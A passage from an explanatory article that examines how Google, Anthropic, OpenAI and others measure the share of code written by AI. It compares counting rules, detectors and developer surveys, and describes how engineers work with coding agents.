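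The 70.6% figure is a reason for caution about the later ones. If Google had left out pasted text, it could have announced a share of about 70% in the spring of 2025, a year before Pichai announced 75%. There is no direct evidence that Google changed its formula in between, but such a change could account for part of the rise.

The share can also rise without the AI writing any better. Google's team began reusing earlier suggestions so that they appeared sooner and more often, and that alone raised the AI share by 41% in relative terms, equivalent to a rise from 20% to about 28%.

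Tabachnyk and colleagues also reported that engineers accepted 45% of suggestions, excluding rejected ones that were on the screen for less than three quarters of a second. This acceptance rate is not the share of code written by AI. A tool that makes few suggestions can have a high acceptance rate and still write very little code.

### Two ways to get from 20% to 80%

Brockman's numbers would be ambiguous even if everyone agreed on how to count. Imagine a team whose engineers write 100 lines a day while AI writes 25. The total is 125 lines and AI's share is 20%. The share can then rise to 80% in very different ways:

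| | Lines by people | Lines by AI | Total | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 25 | 125 | 20% |
| People write as much as before | 100 | 400 | 500 | 80% |
| The total stays the same | 25 | 100 | 125 | 80% |

If people keep writing 100 lines, AI's output has to grow sixteenfold, and the team ends up with four times as much code to review and maintain. If the total stays at 125 lines, AI's output only quadruples, people write a quarter of what they used to, and the team has no more code to review and maintain than before.

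The percentage is 80% either way because it depends only on the ratio between AI's lines and people's lines. If *p* is AI's share, written as a fraction:

```
AI lines = people's lines × p / (1 - p)
```

At 20% of the code, AI writes one line for every four by people, and at 80% it writes four lines for every one. A real team would probably fall between the two cases or outside them. The total amount of code could shrink if engineers used agents mainly to replace long programs with shorter ones.

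Google's rise from 25% to 75% can be read in the same two ways. If its engineers wrote as much by hand in 2026 as in 2024, AI's output grew ninefold and the amount of new code tripled. If the amount of new code stayed the same, AI's output tripled and the engineers wrote a third as much by hand. Pichai's figures can't show which happened, and that matters more than the percentage to anyone worried about overworked reviewers or engineers' jobs.

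### Characters, lines, commits and pull requests

The choice of unit makes a difference too, because AI's changes tend to be larger than people's. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, looked for traces of AI tools in the public repositories of prominent AI developers. They calculated the AI share of the same work in four ways:

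| Period | Submitted pull requests | Merged pull requests | Lines in submitted pull requests | Lines in merged pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 3.0% | 2.2% | 4.3% | 2.7% |
| January to March 2026 | 10.3% | 8.8% | 13.6% | 11.1% |
| April to June 2026 | 16.8% | 16.4% | 22.5% | 20.6% |

In the last three months of 2025, the highest of the four figures was almost twice the lowest. All four are minimums, because much AI-written code shows no sign of AI use. The columns for lines are also inexact, because they count every line of a pull request that shows signs of an AI tool as AI-written, including any that a person wrote.

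AI-assisted commits also tend to be larger than human ones. According to *Agentic Much?* (2026), commits that add one to five lines are 36% less common among AI-assisted commits than among human ones, while the largest commits are almost twice as common. AI's share will therefore usually be higher when measured by lines than by commits.

A share of pull requests can also be far higher than a share of lines, if a little AI-written code is enough for the whole pull request to count. Anthropic's dashboard for companies that use Claude Code counts a pull request if it contains at least one line written with the tool. By that rule, the shop whose AI suggestions made up only 3% of its new lines would report a 30% share of pull requests.

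### In the editor, at the commit or after the merge

Code written in the editor may never reach the shared code base. An engineer may accept a suggestion and then delete it, or a reviewer may reject the whole change. A count made in the editor includes this lost code, unlike a count made after the merge.

Sourcegraph's *Percentage of code written (PCW) by Cody* describes a count of new code inserted into the editor, whatever happens to it afterwards. Cognition's *Percentage of Code Written* describes a count for the company's code editor, Windsurf, made when code is committed. Anthropic's dashboard counts only merged code. In November 2026 Anthropic also specified merged code in a claim about its own work, saying that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company merged, as quoted in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

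Mixing the stages can produce percentages above 100%. *What is the definition of Accepted AI lines*, a help page from the engineering analytics company Span, explains to customers why this can happen when their AI lines are compared with all merged lines. Suppose an agent writes the shop's discount feature three times, at 60 lines each, and the engineer accepts each version but later discards the first two. The engineer then merges the third version with 40 hand-written lines. The editor has recorded 180 accepted lines and the code base has gained 100, so the ratio is 180%, although AI wrote 60% of the merged code.

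Span calls a ratio above 100% a positive sign that developers are using AI. It does show use, but it could just as well mean that the tool needs several attempts to produce code worth keeping.

### Rewritten, generated and renamed code

Much code is written partly by AI and partly by a person, and the published rules divide the credit differently. Suppose AI writes a line of 100 characters and an engineer replaces 30 of them by hand. Google's formula counts 100 accepted characters and 30 typed ones, so the AI share is 77%. Cognition counts only the characters that remain at the commit and credits hand edits to the developer, so the AI share is 70%. Anthropic's dashboard does not count code as AI-written if a person has changed it by more than 20%, so the AI share is zero.

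Cognition's measure also shows how much a change in counting rules can affect the result. Until June 2025, it counted completions as AI-written but left out edits by Windsurf's agent entirely. Most customers had shares of between 30% and 50%. When Cognition began counting the agent's edits, the values rose "dramatically overnight", although customers had not changed how they worked. It now tells customers to expect at least 85%, and often more than 95%. A similar change could affect comparisons between a company's 2024 and 2026 figures.

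The table compares some of the rules. It includes the AI contribution rate from *AI activity and impact*, documentation from JetBrains, a company that makes code editors. The rate is the number of committed lines written by AI divided by the number of all committed lines.

| Measure | Unit | Stage | Left out of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2024 | Characters | Accepted in the editor | All pasted text |
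| Google, 2026 | Characters | Accepted in the editor | Very long pastes and whole files |
| Cognition | Bytes (roughly, characters) | Commit | Large pastes and moved files |
| JetBrains | Lines | Commit | Nothing listed |
| Anthropic's dashboard | Lines or pull requests | Merge | Generated files and very long lines |

Generated files are a problem because ordinary software was writing code long before language models existed. When the shop's engineers install a payment library, the installation program may write thousands of lines listing the exact version of every component, which people usually don't read. Anthropic leaves such files out, while Bodkin and colleagues include them and count at most 20,000 lines per pull request. If an agent ran the installation, one such file could count as AI-written and have more lines than everything else the team produced that week.

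AI also writes a lot of boilerplate, the repetitive code that a program needs but that takes little thought. Cognition says that boilerplate is commonly ten to a hundred times as long as a program's core logic, and that AI is more likely to write the boilerplate. If an engineer spends most of a day writing ten difficult lines and AI writes 100 routine ones around them, AI's share of the code is 91%.

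Renaming is a good test of any definition because it changes a lot of text without changing what the program does. An engineer at the shop wants to rename `order_total`, which occurs on 400 lines, to `basket_total`. If an agent makes the change, JetBrains counts 800 generated lines in its figures for agents, because it counts both deleted and new lines. If the engineer uses the editor's ordinary rename command, the result and its value to the shop are the same, but Google's formula counts almost nothing because hardly any of the text was typed, pasted or accepted from AI.

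None of these measures accounts for who designed the code. Every formula here counts the code that a model wrote overnight from the OpenAI engineer's design as AI-written, although he had already decided how the optimisation should work. An engineer who gets the whole design from a chatbot but types the code by hand will record an AI share of zero.

Cognition acknowledges most of these weaknesses. It recommends its percentage for judging whether a customer is getting more out of the tool over time, which is a more modest use than most headlines make of such numbers. It also warns that two organisations with similar percentages may see different productivity gains.

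### Recording authorship while the code is written

The most reliable way to know who wrote a line of code is to record it when the line is written. Cursor's *AI Code Tracking API* gives companies a record for each commit that separates lines from code completion, lines from its agent and chat, and lines written without AI. A company with such records could report how much of its AI-written code came from completion and how much from delegated tasks, a breakdown that is unclear from Google's figures.

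Git AI, an open-source project, has coding agents report which lines they wrote and stores that record alongside the commit. Its makers reject guessing afterwards from how code looks whether AI wrote it.

To identify AI-written code in a merged pull request, Anthropic's dashboard compares the added lines with what Claude Code produced in sessions from 21 days before the merge to two days after it. The comparison ignores differences in spacing, quotation marks and capital letters. It doesn't credit AI with lines of three characters or fewer, such as a closing bracket. Anthropic describes the result as a deliberate underestimate.

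All these systems can identify AI-written code only from tools that report to them. Anthropic's dashboard can't identify code from a competitor's chatbot, and it leaves out some uses of Claude itself. A company whose engineers use several tools has to combine several records, probably with different counting rules, to publish a single percentage. In surveys, developers estimate their own share, which avoids that work, but each developer decides what counts as AI-written.

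### Looking for traces afterwards

Outsiders rarely have access to a company's records, so researchers search public code for the marks that agents leave. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) reports a search of more than 180 million repositories. Some agents commit under their own account, and others add a line to the commit message or a tag to the programmer's name. Some leave only a settings file, which shows that somebody set up the tool but not that anyone used it.

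Looking for only one kind of mark can miss nearly all of an agent's commits. By autumn 2025 the researchers could find 850,157 commits by Claude Code, but only 28,154 (3.3%) were under the agent's own account. Most of the others had a line in the commit message that named Claude.

The result depends just as much on whether one counts pull requests or commits. A separate count of pull requests found 814,522 from OpenAI's Codex and 5,137 from Claude Code. Among commits, Khosravani and Mockus found 843 from Codex and 850,157 from Claude Code. Codex's commit count is probably so low because teams often combine all the commits of a Codex pull request into one when they merge it, which erases the agent's name. Either count alone would suggest that hardly anybody used one of the two agents.

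These searches are rarely wrong about the agents' own accounts. All 184 commits the researchers checked by hand were genuine. Searches of commit messages were right 75% of the time in the 2025 data and about 90% in the 2026 data. Searches of author names did slightly worse in 2026, partly because some programmers are called Claude. Even a correct match may not mean AI wrote the code. In 7 of 146 cases, a person had written the commit and listed the agent as co-author, so the researchers prefer to call such commits "agent-touched".

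The larger errors come from AI use that leaves no trace, which is normally the case for code completion and answers copied from a chatbot. In projects with at least one marked commit, Khosravani and Mockus found that AI's share of commits rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. That fits a rapid spread of agents after December, but it can't confirm or refute Brockman's 80%, because nobody knows how many commits the search missed.

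Programmers sometimes label AI's work in comments such as "generated by ChatGPT". Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, used such comments to collect 19,816 files. They distinguish AI-generated code, which comes entirely from AI, from AI-involved code, which mixes AI's work with a person's, and consider it "difficult if not impossible" to separate the two accurately in real projects. They checked 100 functions that their method had identified as AI-generated and found that 87 were. Such comments are useful for collecting examples to study, but they can't be used to measure what share of code AI writes, because most programmers have no reason to write them.

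### Detectors that judge the code itself

Detectors are meant to identify AI-written code from the program's text alone. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, trained one and compared it with a dozen others. When each detector was set to wrongly flag 1% of human-written files, their best version caught about 48% of the files that contained AI code, and the strongest competitor caught 36%.

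The detector did best on files that AI had written from scratch and worst on human files in which AI had continued the code or filled a gap, which is the kind of mixture that code completion produces. It also relied heavily on comments, the explanatory notes in code. When the researchers removed the comments, one version's detection rate fell from 47% to 21%, so an engineer who deletes AI's comments may remove much of the evidence that AI wrote the code.

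Xu and colleagues then ran the detector on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, which they treated as entirely human. It flagged fewer than 1% of the files as AI-written. But when it judged single lines, it flagged 17% of them, so a line-by-line count would have wrongly attributed about a sixth of the code to AI.

Researchers can correct for known error rates. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) uses this formula, in which the detection rate is the proportion of AI's code that the detector catches:

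```
estimated AI share = (flagged share - false alarm rate) / (detection rate - false alarm rate)
```

If a detector flags 25% of a company's files, AI may have had a part in about half of the company's files or in most of them, depending on the detection rate. With a false alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 48%, the estimate is (25 − 1) / (48 − 1), or 51%. But the detection rate comes from test files, and the company's own code may be harder to judge. If the detector catches only 30% of AI's files there, the estimate becomes (25 − 1) / (30 − 1), or 83%.

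That may help to explain an odd result in *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026). The share of code that its detectors classified as likely AI-written fell in active repositories between 2021 and 2025, even though many programmers started using AI in those years. The detectors may have become worse at recognising code from newer models. The study calls its results a proxy for actual use, and they are a poor reason to doubt that AI's share has grown.

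### What a usable disclosure would state

Anthropic's figure for AI-written code is for merged code, Google hasn't published the formula behind its own, and Brockman's 80% was not about OpenAI's code in particular. Readers and researchers still tend to treat the companies' figures as interchangeable. Bodkin and colleagues, for example, write that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report AI writing at least 75% of their new code.

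A company could prevent most of this confusion in a short paragraph. With invented numbers, it might read:

> From January to June, we merged 10 million new lines into our main code base, not counting generated files and renamed or moved code. Coding agents wrote 6 million of them, code completion 1.5 million and people 2.5 million. We credit a line to AI if a person changed no more than a fifth of it. A year earlier, by the same rules, agents wrote 1 million lines, completion 1 million and people 6 million.

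The share in this example rises from 25% to 75%, as Google's did. A reader can also see that the total grew by only a quarter, that people wrote less than half as much as before, and that agents accounted for most of the change. The company should also say how it identified AI-written lines and roughly how many it estimates it missed. It could do all of this without publishing code.

The percentage would still be weak evidence of whether the engineers got more done or understood what they merged. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures for companies that use AI to develop AI, arguing that none is reliable alone. The measures include how staff divide their time and how often faults get past review, both of which would suit a bank or an online shop as well as an AI company. Chan and colleagues accept that some of the figures are commercially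 sensitive, and suggest that companies could share those only with auditors or government officials.

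## What other companies and surveys of programmers report

Like Brockman's remark, an earlier one by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, became a statistic about a whole company. In 2025 Amodei recalled predicting that AI would write 90% of code within six months, and said this was now "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When the interviewer asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, he said it was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly". Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, checked the claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* and concluded that only a minority of teams had reached about 90%, and that the average for merged lines across the company was more like 50%. In 2026 The Next Web was still repeating the 90% as a figure for all of Anthropic.

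Anthropic has since published a measured share. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged to production as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code's first release in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also estimated the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. TechSpot reported one such estimate, "90%-plus", from the finance chief, Krishna Rao.

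Anthropic considers the May figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work and the total includes code generated by ordinary software. If the company merged 100 lines, and Claude wrote 82, an installation program generated 9 and people typed 9, Claude's share would be 82%. But Claude would have written about 90% of the lines written by Claude or people. Anthropic's customer dashboard excludes generated files, so a customer's percentage is not quite comparable with Anthropic's own.

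Anthropic also reported how much the total amount of code grew, which Google has not done. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Even if Claude now writes all of that code, only about an eighth of it replaces what engineers used to write by hand, and the rest is additional. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures quantity, not quality.

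### Snap's share, Meta's target and Microsoft's forecast

Snap, the company behind Snapchat, said in 2026 that AI generated 65% of its new code, and reportedly adjusted its planned headcount. Its wording is close to Google's, and neither statement specifies how the code was counted.

Meta's similar number is a target. For 2026, the company wants 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit. If all engineers committed equal amounts of code and the other 35% didn't use AI, Meta could meet the target with AI involved in about 49% of its code (65% of 75%). "Use AI for" is also broader than "generated by AI", since it could include asking a chatbot to check a hand-written function.

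Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, has predicted that AI will generate 95% of all code within five years. The prediction covers code everywhere, so the share of Microsoft's own code that AI writes can't confirm it.

| Company | Date | Figure | What it covers | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | 90% | Code on "many teams" | Chief executive's statement |
| Anthropic | January 2026 | 70% to 90% | The company's code | Spokesperson's estimate |
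| Anthropic | May 2026 | More than 80% | Lines merged to production | Measurement |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | More than 90% | Merged code | Company's statement |
| Snap | By April 2026 | 65% | New code | Company's statement |
| Meta | For 2026 | 65% of engineers | Engineers who use AI for over 75% of their committed code | Target |
| Microsoft | Before April 2026 | 95% within five years | All code, at any company | Forecast |

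Amodei was wrong more about the date than the direction, but his prediction is still a reason to be careful with forecasts, even from people who know the technology well. At least half a year after he had said the 90% prediction was true, Anthropic was still reporting "more than 80%" by a later and stricter measure.

### Developers' own estimates of AI's share

Surveys cover many more employers, but respondents have to estimate what a company could count. Most of the organisations that run them also have products to sell. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) comes from the maker of SonarQube, a tool that checks code for faults. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) comes from a company that sells AI coding tools. New Relic, which sells software for monitoring live systems, commissioned a survey of managers that EconoTimes cited alongside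 Google's 75%. *The Hype Meets the Data*, by the blogger Askayo (2026), summarises the results of State of Web Dev AI, an open survey.

| Survey | When | Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | October 2025 | 979 people who write code or manage developers | Their code in 2025 that AI "generated or significantly assisted" | Average of 42% |
| State of Web Dev AI | 2026 | 7,258 web developers in the whole survey | Their code that AI generated | Average of about 56%, against 28% in 2025 |
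| JetBrains | May to July 2026 | More than 15,000 professional developers | Last month's code for work that agents "fully generated" | Average of about 47% |
| New Relic | Published June 2026 | 200 US technology managers | Their organisation's weekly code that AI generated or significantly refactored | 67% chose a share between 51% and 75% |

Sonar's 42% and JetBrains' 47%, from surveys eight months apart, are not directly comparable because Sonar's question was much broader. JetBrains counted only code that agents wrote in full. Its respondents said they wrote 38% themselves with some AI assistance and 27% without AI.

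These three averages add up to 112%. Respondents chose ranges such as 1–20% or 81–99%, and JetBrains used the middle of each range, which can push the total above 100%. For example, if agents write 95% of a developer's code, AI assists with 4% and the developer writes 1% alone, JetBrains records 90%, 10.5% and 10.5%, a total of 111%. Scaling the averages down to 100% gives roughly 42% by agents, 34% with assistance and 24% by hand. By this estimate, AI had some part in about three quarters of the code. Sonar's respondents had expected 55% for 2026, but Sonar asked them to count only significant assistance.

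JetBrains' results are the closest thing to a test of Brockman's "80% of your code". Half a year after December 2025, about 22% of developers said that agents wrote more than 80% of their code. The proportion was about 16% in Europe and the UK, 32–35% in East Asia, and 42% among people whose main tool was OpenAI's Codex. AI use also varied by programming language. Developers working mainly in C and C++ still wrote 38% of their code without AI.

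An average over developers can still be very different from a share of all code. Suppose one developer produces 1,000 lines, 90% of them with an agent, and another produces 100 lines, 10% with an agent. The average of their answers is 50%, but agents wrote 910 of the 1,100 lines, or 83%. If heavy users of agents also produce the most code, which seems likely, JetBrains' 47% understates the agents' share of all the code its respondents produced. A company-wide figure such as Google's gives more weight to developers who produce more code.

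The results also depend on who answered. Everyone in Sonar's sample had used AI at work in the past year, so the 42% leaves out people who don't use it. Sonar also invited its own user community, according to its *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* (2026). beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* (2026) similarly warns that developers who already use and care about AI are more likely to complete a survey about it. JetBrains set quotas by region and reweighted its answers, partly to avoid giving its own customers too much influence. Its sample is therefore the most convincing of the three, though these steps can't correct developers' bad guesses.

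The surveys also depend on memory. JetBrains asked about the previous month, while Sonar asked about several years at once, and its respondents put AI's share at 6% for 2023 and 19% for 2024. Hardly anyone can remember precisely how much of their code came from AI two years earlier, and a person filling in five years in a row may just enter rising numbers. The steep growth in Sonar's chart is therefore weaker evidence than a change between two surveys that ask the same question a year apart, as State of Web Dev AI did.

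### Use and trust, and how wording changes the answers

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), which drew 30,903 responses, announced that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, up from 31% a year before. Most of that leap probably comes from a new question. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), respondents rated their trust in the accuracy of AI's output: 33% trusted it and 46% distrusted it. In 2026 they chose the conditions under which they trusted it:

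| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| When I can easily verify the output | 48% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12% |

The 87% combines the first four answers. A developer who trusts AI only with low-risk tasks counts as trusting it in 2026, but could reasonably have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025. Counting only those who trust it with many tasks gives 23%. Stack Overflow also asked in both years how favourable people felt about using AI tools at work, and the favourable share rose only slightly, from 60% to 62%.

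The question about use also changed. In 2025, 51% of professional developers used AI tools daily. The corresponding figure in Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) seems to be 73%, but it covers only people who already use coding assistants or agents. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that the 2026 survey also dropped the question that identified professional developers, so the group being compared is slightly different.

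The rise in the use of agents is better supported. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a smaller survey from April 2026, in which 37% of respondents used agents at work daily, up from 14% in 2025. Among developers, the figure was 40%. Yet JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) put daily use at 68% a few months later. Some developers will have started using agents in between, but the definition of an agent may also explain part of the gap. Stack Overflow's 2025 survey described agents as working with "minimal to no direct human intervention", so developers who approve every step an agent takes might answer that they don't use one.

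Stack Overflow recruits survey respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list. That could leave out some of the heaviest AI users, since 64% of people in the 2026 survey said they visited the site less for simple questions. The company also has conflicting interests in AI, because chatbots take visitors away from its website but it licenses its archive of answers to companies that want to improve their AI.

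DORA, Google's research programme on how organisations build and release software, measures trust differently from the other surveys. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) drew on answers from nearly 5,000 technology professionals. Of these, 90% used AI at work and more than 80% believed it had made them more productive (Google Cloud, 2025). But only 24% trusted it a lot or a great deal, and 30% trusted it little or not at all (Google, *How are developers using AI?*, 2025). Because Google sells AI coding tools, its finding of low trust is more persuasive than its findings on use and productivity.

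Sonar, which sells the code-checking tool SonarQube, can also benefit from low trust in AI-generated code. It says 96% of developers do not fully trust such code, but that figure includes everyone who did not "completely agree" that the code works correctly, even those who somewhat agreed. Sonar (2026) also advertises that SonarQube users are 44% less likely to suffer outages caused by AI code. Teams that buy a checking tool may have been more careful to begin with, so the comparison doesn't show that the tool prevented outages.

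Estimates of time saved can change even more abruptly. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a finding by Atlassian, which sells software for planning and tracking work, that the proportion of developers who reported saving ten or more hours a week with AI fell from 68% to 26% in a year. The tools probably did not become so much less useful while more people were adopting agents. Developers may have started counting the time they spend correcting AI's work, or come to see the new pace as normal. The earlier figure was also suspiciously high, because developers in the Microsoft survey spent less than six hours a week writing code.

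In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without any AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have considered the biases in such an estimate.

### Two studies of business results

The Next Web contrasted Brockman's 80% with two far less favourable results. In a February 2026 working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, 80% of companies actively using AI reported no measurable impact on productivity. A 2025 report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) concluded that 95% of corporate AI pilot projects had produced no return on investment.

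The working paper relied on what companies reported about their overall productivity, and programming is a small part of most businesses. If programmers did 1% of the work at a supermarket chain and AI doubled their output, the chain's total output would rise by about 1%, which its managers could easily miss among changes in prices, wages and the weather. A company may also be "actively using AI" to write letters and answer customers without giving its programmers a coding agent.

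The MIT report judged pilots by yet another outcome, their financial return. An AI assistant for customer service can fail because customers dislike it, even if AI wrote all its code. A coding tool can save engineers time without making the company money, for example if they spend that time on features nobody buys.

Neither study measured how much code AI writes, so their results could be right even if AI writes 80% of the code at an AI laboratory. Such a laboratory is also unusual because software is a large part of what it makes and its engineers help to build the coding tools they use. The MIT report came out in 2025 and the working paper only two months after December, so neither provides much evidence about the agents Brockman was describing. The studies are more relevant to investors who expect a high share of AI-written code to raise profits soon, because they suggest that most companies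 had yet to see such profits.

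## What engineers at OpenAI and Google now do

Engineers who work through coding agents spend much of the day describing tasks, gathering the information the agents need and judging the results. The most detailed account from OpenAI is Ryan Lopopolo's article about his own team's experiment, in which the team built the product of about a million lines without typing any code. Usage records cover nearly all of the other staff but can't show whether their work was any good. Google's engineers have published studies of particular projects, and most of the complaints come from employees who spoke to reporters anonymously.

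### One task, from specification to merge

If the online shop's engineers worked as Lopopolo's team does, they would start on the 10% discount by writing a specification. The discount applies to orders of at least €100 before delivery charges, customers cannot combine it with a voucher, and a customer who returns one of two €60 lamps gets €48 back. These conditions would also serve to judge the result. Lopopolo's team made slow progress at first, which he blames on the engineers specifying too little, not on Codex's abilities.

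A specification can be short if its author already knows what to build. Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, gave Claude Code a three-paragraph description of a system Google had been trying to build since the previous year. She wrote in a post, which Willison (2026) reproduced, that Claude Code took an hour to generate what Google had built. She called the result a toy version. She also said it drew on existing ideas, so the hour does not include the time people had already spent working out what they wanted.

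The agent also needs context, the information about the shop and its code that the specification leaves out. If the sales manager settled the refund rule over lunch, someone has to write it down where the agent can read it. Lopopolo's team first put everything in one long instruction file, but the file crowded out the task and soon went out of date. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that tells the agent where to look. Another agent regularly searches the documentation for outdated passages and proposes corrections.

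While the first agent works on the discount, the engineer can set a second one to work on prices in Swiss francs. Running several agents at once is common at OpenAI. Johnston and colleagues analysed the company's usage records and found that nearly 29% of the staff who used Codex had five or more agents running at once at some point in a week in June 2026. An overlap of 30 seconds was enough to count, so the figure doesn't mean that they supervised five agents all day.

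A person or an agent then has to check the change. On Lopopolo's team, Codex reviews its own work, asks other agents for reviews and revises the code until they have no more objections. It can also run the program and record one video of a fault and another after the fix. Without opening the code, an engineer at the shop could watch the checkout charge €90 for a €100 order. Even so, people's capacity to check the product became the bottleneck for Lopopolo's team.

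If the agent has copied the discount rule into three places, the engineer can ask it to use a single copy. Lopopolo's team also tries to prevent similar mistakes by turning a reviewer's comment into written guidance or an automatic check. The check's error message includes instructions for the agent on how to fix the problem.

The last step is merging the change, which on this team the agent often does itself. People may review pull requests but don't have to, although OpenAI holds a human responsible for all merged code. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce changes much faster than people can examine them, it is better to correct mistakes later than to wait. He adds that this would be irresponsible on a team with less output. The team was also building a new product, used by people inside OpenAI and some outside testers, so a mistake would do less harm than in a bank's payment system.

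The agents copied bad patterns along with good ones, and for a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They now have agents look for bad patterns and propose repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Lopopolo estimates that the product took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but nobody built it by hand for comparison. He doesn't know how well the design of a code base written by agents will stay coherent over several years.

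### Brockman's instructions to OpenAI's teams

On 5 February 2026, six days before Lopopolo's article appeared, Brockman posted on X the advice that OpenAI had given its own teams. He set two goals for the end of March. The first was that staff would turn to an agent for any technical task before opening an editor or a terminal, the window in which programmers type commands. The second was that the company would have assessed the normal way of using agents as safe, without restricting it so much that people constantly had to ask for extra permissions.

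Brockman advised each team to appoint an "agents captain" to work out where agents could help, and to make its internal tools usable by agents. He wanted engineers to keep an instruction file for each project and update it whenever an agent made a mistake. He also wanted tests that run quickly, since an agent may run them many times during one task.

He told reviewers to hold AI-written code to at least the same standard as human-written code, and to make sure that whoever submits it understands it. Lopopolo described a less strict practice, in which a change can go through without any human review. His team was running an experiment, so the two accounts needn't conflict, but it is hard to tell from them how closely a typical OpenAI engineer reads an agent's code.

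### What OpenAI's usage records measure

By June 2026, nearly 98% of OpenAI's employees used Codex, up from roughly 40% in August 2025, according to The Next Web's report on the paper by Johnston and colleagues. The paper counts people who used Codex at least once in the previous 28 days, as a share of those who used either Codex or ChatGPT, so a recruiter who tried Codex once in that period counts the same as an engineer who runs agents all day.

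The paper's other main measure is output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model generates. It compares OpenAI's staff with people at other organisations and with individual account holders:

| | OpenAI staff | Other organisations | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex in the past 28 days | Nearly 98% | 17.3% | Under 1% |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 99.8% | 63.3% | 16.5% |
| Codex users who ran only one agent at a time that week | 10.7% | 67.4% | 63.9% |
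| Codex users who used a saved workflow that week | 96.2% | 30.4% | 25.7% |

The 99.8% is Codex's share of the text that staff generated with Codex and ChatGPT combined. It does not measure how much of OpenAI's code AI wrote, because it excludes everything that people typed. Agents also generate far more text than chatbots, so a few heavy users can raise the share. At other organisations, Codex produced most of the tokens although fewer than one in five users had used it.

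Engineers at OpenAI switched to Codex before other staff, and by March 2026 the average engineer used it for more than 90% of output tokens. In legal and recruiting, the share was close to zero in January, reached about 20% by early April and rose to roughly 75% within a month. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) adds that the number of non-developers at the company using Codex grew twelvefold from August 2025. More than a quarter of what people in business roles did with Codex was engineering or coding, so some staff could now have an agent build a small tool that they previously had to ask a programmer for.

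Johnston and colleagues point out that the rapid switch coincided with a company-wide campaign that included training sessions. The switch also came just after Brockman's deadline. People may have adopted Codex because it was useful, because management wanted them to, or both, and the records don't show which.

The median engineer at OpenAI generated 27 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median researcher 56 times as many. Token counts are a poor measure of how much more work they finished, because an agent that gets the shop's discount right on its fifth attempt generates more tokens than one that succeeds immediately. The records also show that constant use was unusual. On 11 June the median employee had agents running for a total of 2.5 hours. An employee at the 99th percentile had agents running for a total of about 71 hours a day, roughly the same as three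 agents working around the clock.

Some of Codex's use is still conversation. In about 40% of exchanges across all users, Codex used no outside tools, such as those for running commands or searching websites. An AI model estimated how long people would have needed for the tasks by reading requests from a small sample of individual users, so the estimates don't describe OpenAI's engineers.

All the authors work for OpenAI or were its paid contractors. They acknowledge that the setting was favourable, because staff can use Codex without limits, know the models well and can easily ask colleagues for help. The paper is good evidence that agents became an ordinary tool across the company and that many people run several at once. It doesn't measure how much code survived review or how long people worked.

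### Google's sixfold migration

Pichai's one example of engineers directing "task forces" of agents was the sixfold code migration. A migration can be a huge job even when customers notice no difference. Suppose the shop numbers its orders with a type of whole number that can't go above 2,147,483,647. Before the order numbers reach that limit, the engineers have to switch to a larger type everywhere the code stores an order number, passes it on or does arithmetic with it, and then check that nothing has broken.

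At Google, an earlier migration of a single kind of identification number took about two years by hand, according to *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025). Ordinary search-and-replace found places that needed no change and missed others that did. A language model is better at handling the many ways programmers have written the same thing. The work also suits a model because it divides into small pieces and the old program serves as a guide.

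Pichai said the system had three kinds of agent: planners, orchestrators and coders. *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* (Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system with the same three roles, probably the one he meant. This system moves AI models from TensorFlow, an older Google toolkit for building them, to a newer one called JAX. Google has thousands of models to move, and doing so by hand would take hundreds of years of expert work.

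The planner works out how the parts of a model depend on each other and divides the job into steps, usually of no more than a few hundred new lines. The orchestrator passes these steps to the coder in manageable groups and decides what to do if one fails. The coder writes the new code, builds it and runs tests. Engineers supply "playbooks", written guidance based partly on migrations people have already completed, and review and repair the result.

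The paper's main speed estimate rests on two models. A person needed about 16 hours to migrate the first by hand and about two hours to review and fix the agents' version. For the second, the times were about 32 hours and five. Google's earlier studies found smaller savings:

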